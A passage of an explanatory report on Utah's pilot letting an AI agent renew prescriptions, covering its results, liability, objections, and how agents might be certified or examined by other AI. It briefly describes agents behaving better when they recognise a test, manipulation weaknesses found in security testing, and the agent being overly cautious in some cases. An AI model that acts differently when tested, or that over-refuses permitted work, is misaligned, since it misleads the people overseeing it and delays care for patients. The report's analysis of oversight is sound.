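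Even if each of the 250 patients in the first phase made one request and doctors found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, using the usual 95% limit. After 1,250 cases with no dangerous renewals, the limit falls to about 0.24%, which would still allow 240 in every 100,000. The first 250 patients also have to represent the whole drug list, but most will probably want common drugs, so doctors may not see a request for flecainide before they stop checking in advance. A separate quota for each of the riskier drugs would solve this problem.

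### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement places most of the legal risk on Doctronic. It makes the company fully responsible for running and monitoring the system, and leaves injured patients free to seek any remedy the law offers. Doctronic must also cover the AI office and the licensing division against claims that arise from its work. If the agent wrongly renews a blood thinner and the patient haemorrhages, the patient can sue Doctronic, and the company has promised to bear the cost of any related claim against those two agencies.

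The licensing division has given Doctronic's clinicians an unusual protection. It has agreed not to discipline them merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. This avoids blaming clinicians for cases they never saw. But patients usually assume that the professional named on a prescription is accountable for the decision, and in these cases the company is accountable instead, mostly in court.

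Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out how to treat such a claim, mostly because nobody has asked them to. According to TechTarget, she also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, and Utah's slides list changes to the terms and conditions to clarify liability.

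### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the program only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that doctors use refills to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works, so a refill isn't a clerical task. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

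The state refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the agent has to ask about the things the board listed, and that a doctor still approved every renewal. The doctors' approval was a good reason not to suspend phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen when that approval stopped. The state also denied having any financial motive. Its denial doesn't cover Doctronic, and a company that charges for each renewal has a reason to approve more of them.

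Other groups focused on the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organization, objected that human review would become episodic instead of continuous. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as finding an answer. An accurate agent might provide judgment and context, but accountability depends on contract terms and the courts.

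The dispute was also about who was entitled to decide. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program. The medical board only advises, so it couldn't veto the pilot. The state has since formed a working group with the medical board, as well as an advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts that includes Mello.

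### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The published percentages work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| What the agent did | Requests | What the first doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 appropriate; 65 needed more information |
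| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 rightly passed on; 87 overly cautious |

A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This count is generous, because the second review could only raise the score. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first had accepted if they had reviewed those too.

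The state says in its slides that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible standard, since doctors who disagree with a colleague aren't necessarily right. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor might not learn of it either, and both would approve the renewal. Zanolini found the same weakness in approvers that all read one invoice. The American College of Physicians likewise told the medical board in a letter that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

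Utah has taken steps towards better evidence. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record for renewals, and the state's slides list better health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The state has also begun an independent evaluation. A stronger test would have a doctor who hadn't seen the agent's recommendation question the patient separately, and evaluators would then compare the two decisions.

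About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring about the whole arrangement, but it is weak evidence about the agent alone, because doctors had approved every renewal. An outside security test found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, but the state thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. Doctronic used a previously published scale of medical risk to rate the disagreements it reported between the AI and the doctors, and it rated none above minor-to-moderate. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience and service in several languages.

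If phase three had applied, the 65 renewals that the first doctor questioned would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Most of the 65 were probably harmless, as the second doctors' opinions suggest. A monthly sample of 5–10% would have included between three and seven of them, after the patients had received their drugs. The phase-three sample can therefore reveal that the agent is getting worse, but it hardly protects individual patients.

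### From renewals to first prescriptions

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its 12-month term began when the agreement was signed, so it ended in October 2026 unless the state granted an extension, which the agreement allows for up to 12 months. It isn't clear whether Doctronic received one.

Utah has meanwhile allowed other companies to do more. In one pilot, Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, again with staged checks and no endorsement (Utah Department of Commerce). In October, the state announced agreements with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). Three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*,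 2026). One of the three, from Nolla Health, covers first prescriptions for acne (Lund, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026).

In April, the state defended Doctronic's pilot partly by saying that its agent couldn't start new prescriptions. Less than six months later, another company had permission to start them. Acne treatment may be a reasonable next step, but Mello had warned of this kind of expansion, and it came before the state had published any results from a phase in which renewals went out without a doctor's prior approval.

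Utah seems to have learned from its first agreement, with Doctronic. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new pilots have outside evaluators. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla's parent company, the 12-month trial begins when customers can use the service, so preparation time no longer shortens it. But the clause preserving legal remedies covers users who are "physically harmed", while the one in Doctronic's agreement covers anyone harmed. A patient whose data leaked might still have a claim under privacy law, but would have to find support for it elsewhere in the contract.

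### What developers disclose

Doctronic's contract with Utah requires it to send the state monthly figures on the renewals its agent accepts and refuses, how often doctors agree, and what users complain about. Researchers often can't get this kind of information by asking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) relied entirely on public information and correspondence with developers. It records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, as of the end of 2025. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but they offered substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

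Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%), so developers were much more willing to describe what their agents do than how they had tested them. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The others may have used well-tested models, since nearly all relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but tests of those models would not have covered the agents' own tools and permissions.

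An empty entry means the researchers found nothing published, but the company may still have run tests. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it wouldn't include one like Doctronic's.

Some of this is now out of date. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published miss rates for the approvers in their coding agents, and outsiders tested both companies' approvers. Buyers of those two products now know far more than they could have when the Index closed. But the companies chose most of the tests themselves, and there is little sign of similar figures for the Index's 13 business-software agents, which often handle other people's records.

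### Who could vouch for an agent

Certification naturally starts with developers' own tests, because developers know their products best and can stop a release. They also decide what to test and what to publish. Hiring an outside tester, as Anthropic did to compare auto mode with Auto-review, makes the result more credible, but the developer still chooses what to test.

Outside assessors can see more when they work inside a company. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI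 can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners. That comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like the embedded assessors, these auditors will examine a developer. A hospital couldn't tell from a good report on that developer whether an agent that another firm built on the developer's model is safe for the hospital's patients.

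The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work in 2026 on standards for agents, including their security and how to identify them. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, and it doesn't license products. It could still help certifiers by defining terms such as "scope" and "miss rate" and how to measure them, since certificates based on different tests are hard to compare.

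Europe's conformity assessment can cover an agent itself. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the AI Act's requirements for its intended purpose. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does this assessment itself. An agent that renews prescriptions would probably count as medical-device software and need assessment by an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which addresses the problem of outdated certificates. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system with clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. An agent that gains a new tool or adapts to its user may gradually become different from the system the provider assessed, without any single change being large enough to count as substantial.

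AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance. Independent auditors check an agent and the controls around it. This combination is attractive because an insurer loses money if it relies on a bad test. However, an insurer only needs to charge enough to cover failures, and may have little reason to prevent them. If one action in 10,000 causes a $500 loss, the insurer can charge an extra five cents per action and let the losses continue. It also has little reason to care about harm that the policy doesn't cover, such as a stranger's wasted time.

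Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI to be licensed by sector, under standards comparable to those for human clinicians. He told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, "whether or not we want to call it that". Utah is considering four long-term models. In one, which resembles a doctor's career, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterwards. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

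| Candidate | What it assesses | Who pays | What it can inspect | What it can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Model, sometimes the agent | Developer | Everything | Its own release |
| Embedded assessors | Developer and its models | Depends on the assessor | Internal material, within agreed limits | Nothing; can publish |
| NIST | Nothing; writes standards | US taxpayers | What companies share | Nothing |
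| EU conformity assessment | Agent, if high-risk, for a stated purpose | Provider | The system and its documentation | Authorities can order it off the market |
| Illinois audits | Developer | Probably the developer | What the audit requires | Nothing directly |
| AIUC-1 | Agent and its operator's controls | Company seeking the certificate | What the applicant provides | Use of the certificate |
| Utah's waivers | Agent, for one task | State and company | Monthly reports, logs and samples | Any further use under the waiver |

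The assessors with the deepest access generally can't stop an agent. METR's staff have inside access to Anthropic but can't halt a product. Utah can end Doctronic's permission at any time and for any reason, but it has relied mainly on the company's own reports. To fix this, a regulator could make independent assessors' access to an agent's records a condition of permission, and pay the assessors from a fee that the agent's developer can't withhold.

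A hospital might also need several assessments. Illinois's auditors could examine the company that makes the model, a private auditor could test the finished agent, and a medical regulator could decide whether the results justify letting it treat patients. If the hospital then gives the agent access to a new drug, only the assessment of the company would clearly remain valid.

### AI systems as examiners

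AI already does some of the checking in Utah. Under Doctronic's proposal, a language model reviews every patient interaction. AI systems could go further and certify other agents, with one model writing test cases, running the agent through them and deciding whether it passes.

The best argument for AI examiners is speed. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a dangerous prescription renewal less than once in 10,000 cases, an examiner needs about 30,000 cases without a single failure. A doctor spending two minutes on each case would need 1,000 hours, and would have to start again every week if Doctronic changed its agent weekly. An AI examiner could repeat the whole test overnight, so the certificate could cover each new version.

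The size of such a test can make it seem more reliable than it is. The 30,000 cases have to resemble those of real patients, and an examiner that invents them may leave out the same rare drug interaction that the agent overlooks. Goel and colleagues found that models give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. An agent may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a patient. Adding more simulated cases doesn't solve these problems, so the examiner needs some evidence from outside the simulation, such as real patients' outcomes, pharmacy records or cases that doctors have judged without seeing the AI's answer.

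A body of people would first have to decide what the agent must achieve. In Utah's results, the agent was overly cautious in 87 of every 1,000 requests, while a doctor wanted more information about 65 of the renewals it recommended. Making it less cautious would spare some patients a delay but might let more doubtful renewals through. An AI examiner could estimate how many, but it can't settle how much extra risk patients should bear for a quicker refill. Oskowitz has spoken of tuning the agent to approve more, the state says it isn't rushing to reduce the caution, and patients may have a different view from either.

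The body would also have to decide which changes to an agent end its certificate. It might let the AI examiner alone clear a small software correction, require fresh tests with doctors before the agent renews prescriptions for a new drug, and restart the full staged review when Doctronic replaces the underlying model. Someone also has to hear appeals from companies that think their agents failed unfairly and from patients injured by certified agents.

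Finally, the body would need to test the examiner. It could secretly give the examiner agents with known faults, such as one that ignores kidney disease when renewing metformin, a diabetes drug, and see whether the examiner passes them. An examiner that passed too many would lose its role. The people who run the body would then have to decide whether to withdraw certificates already issued, including some for agents that thousands of patients were using.
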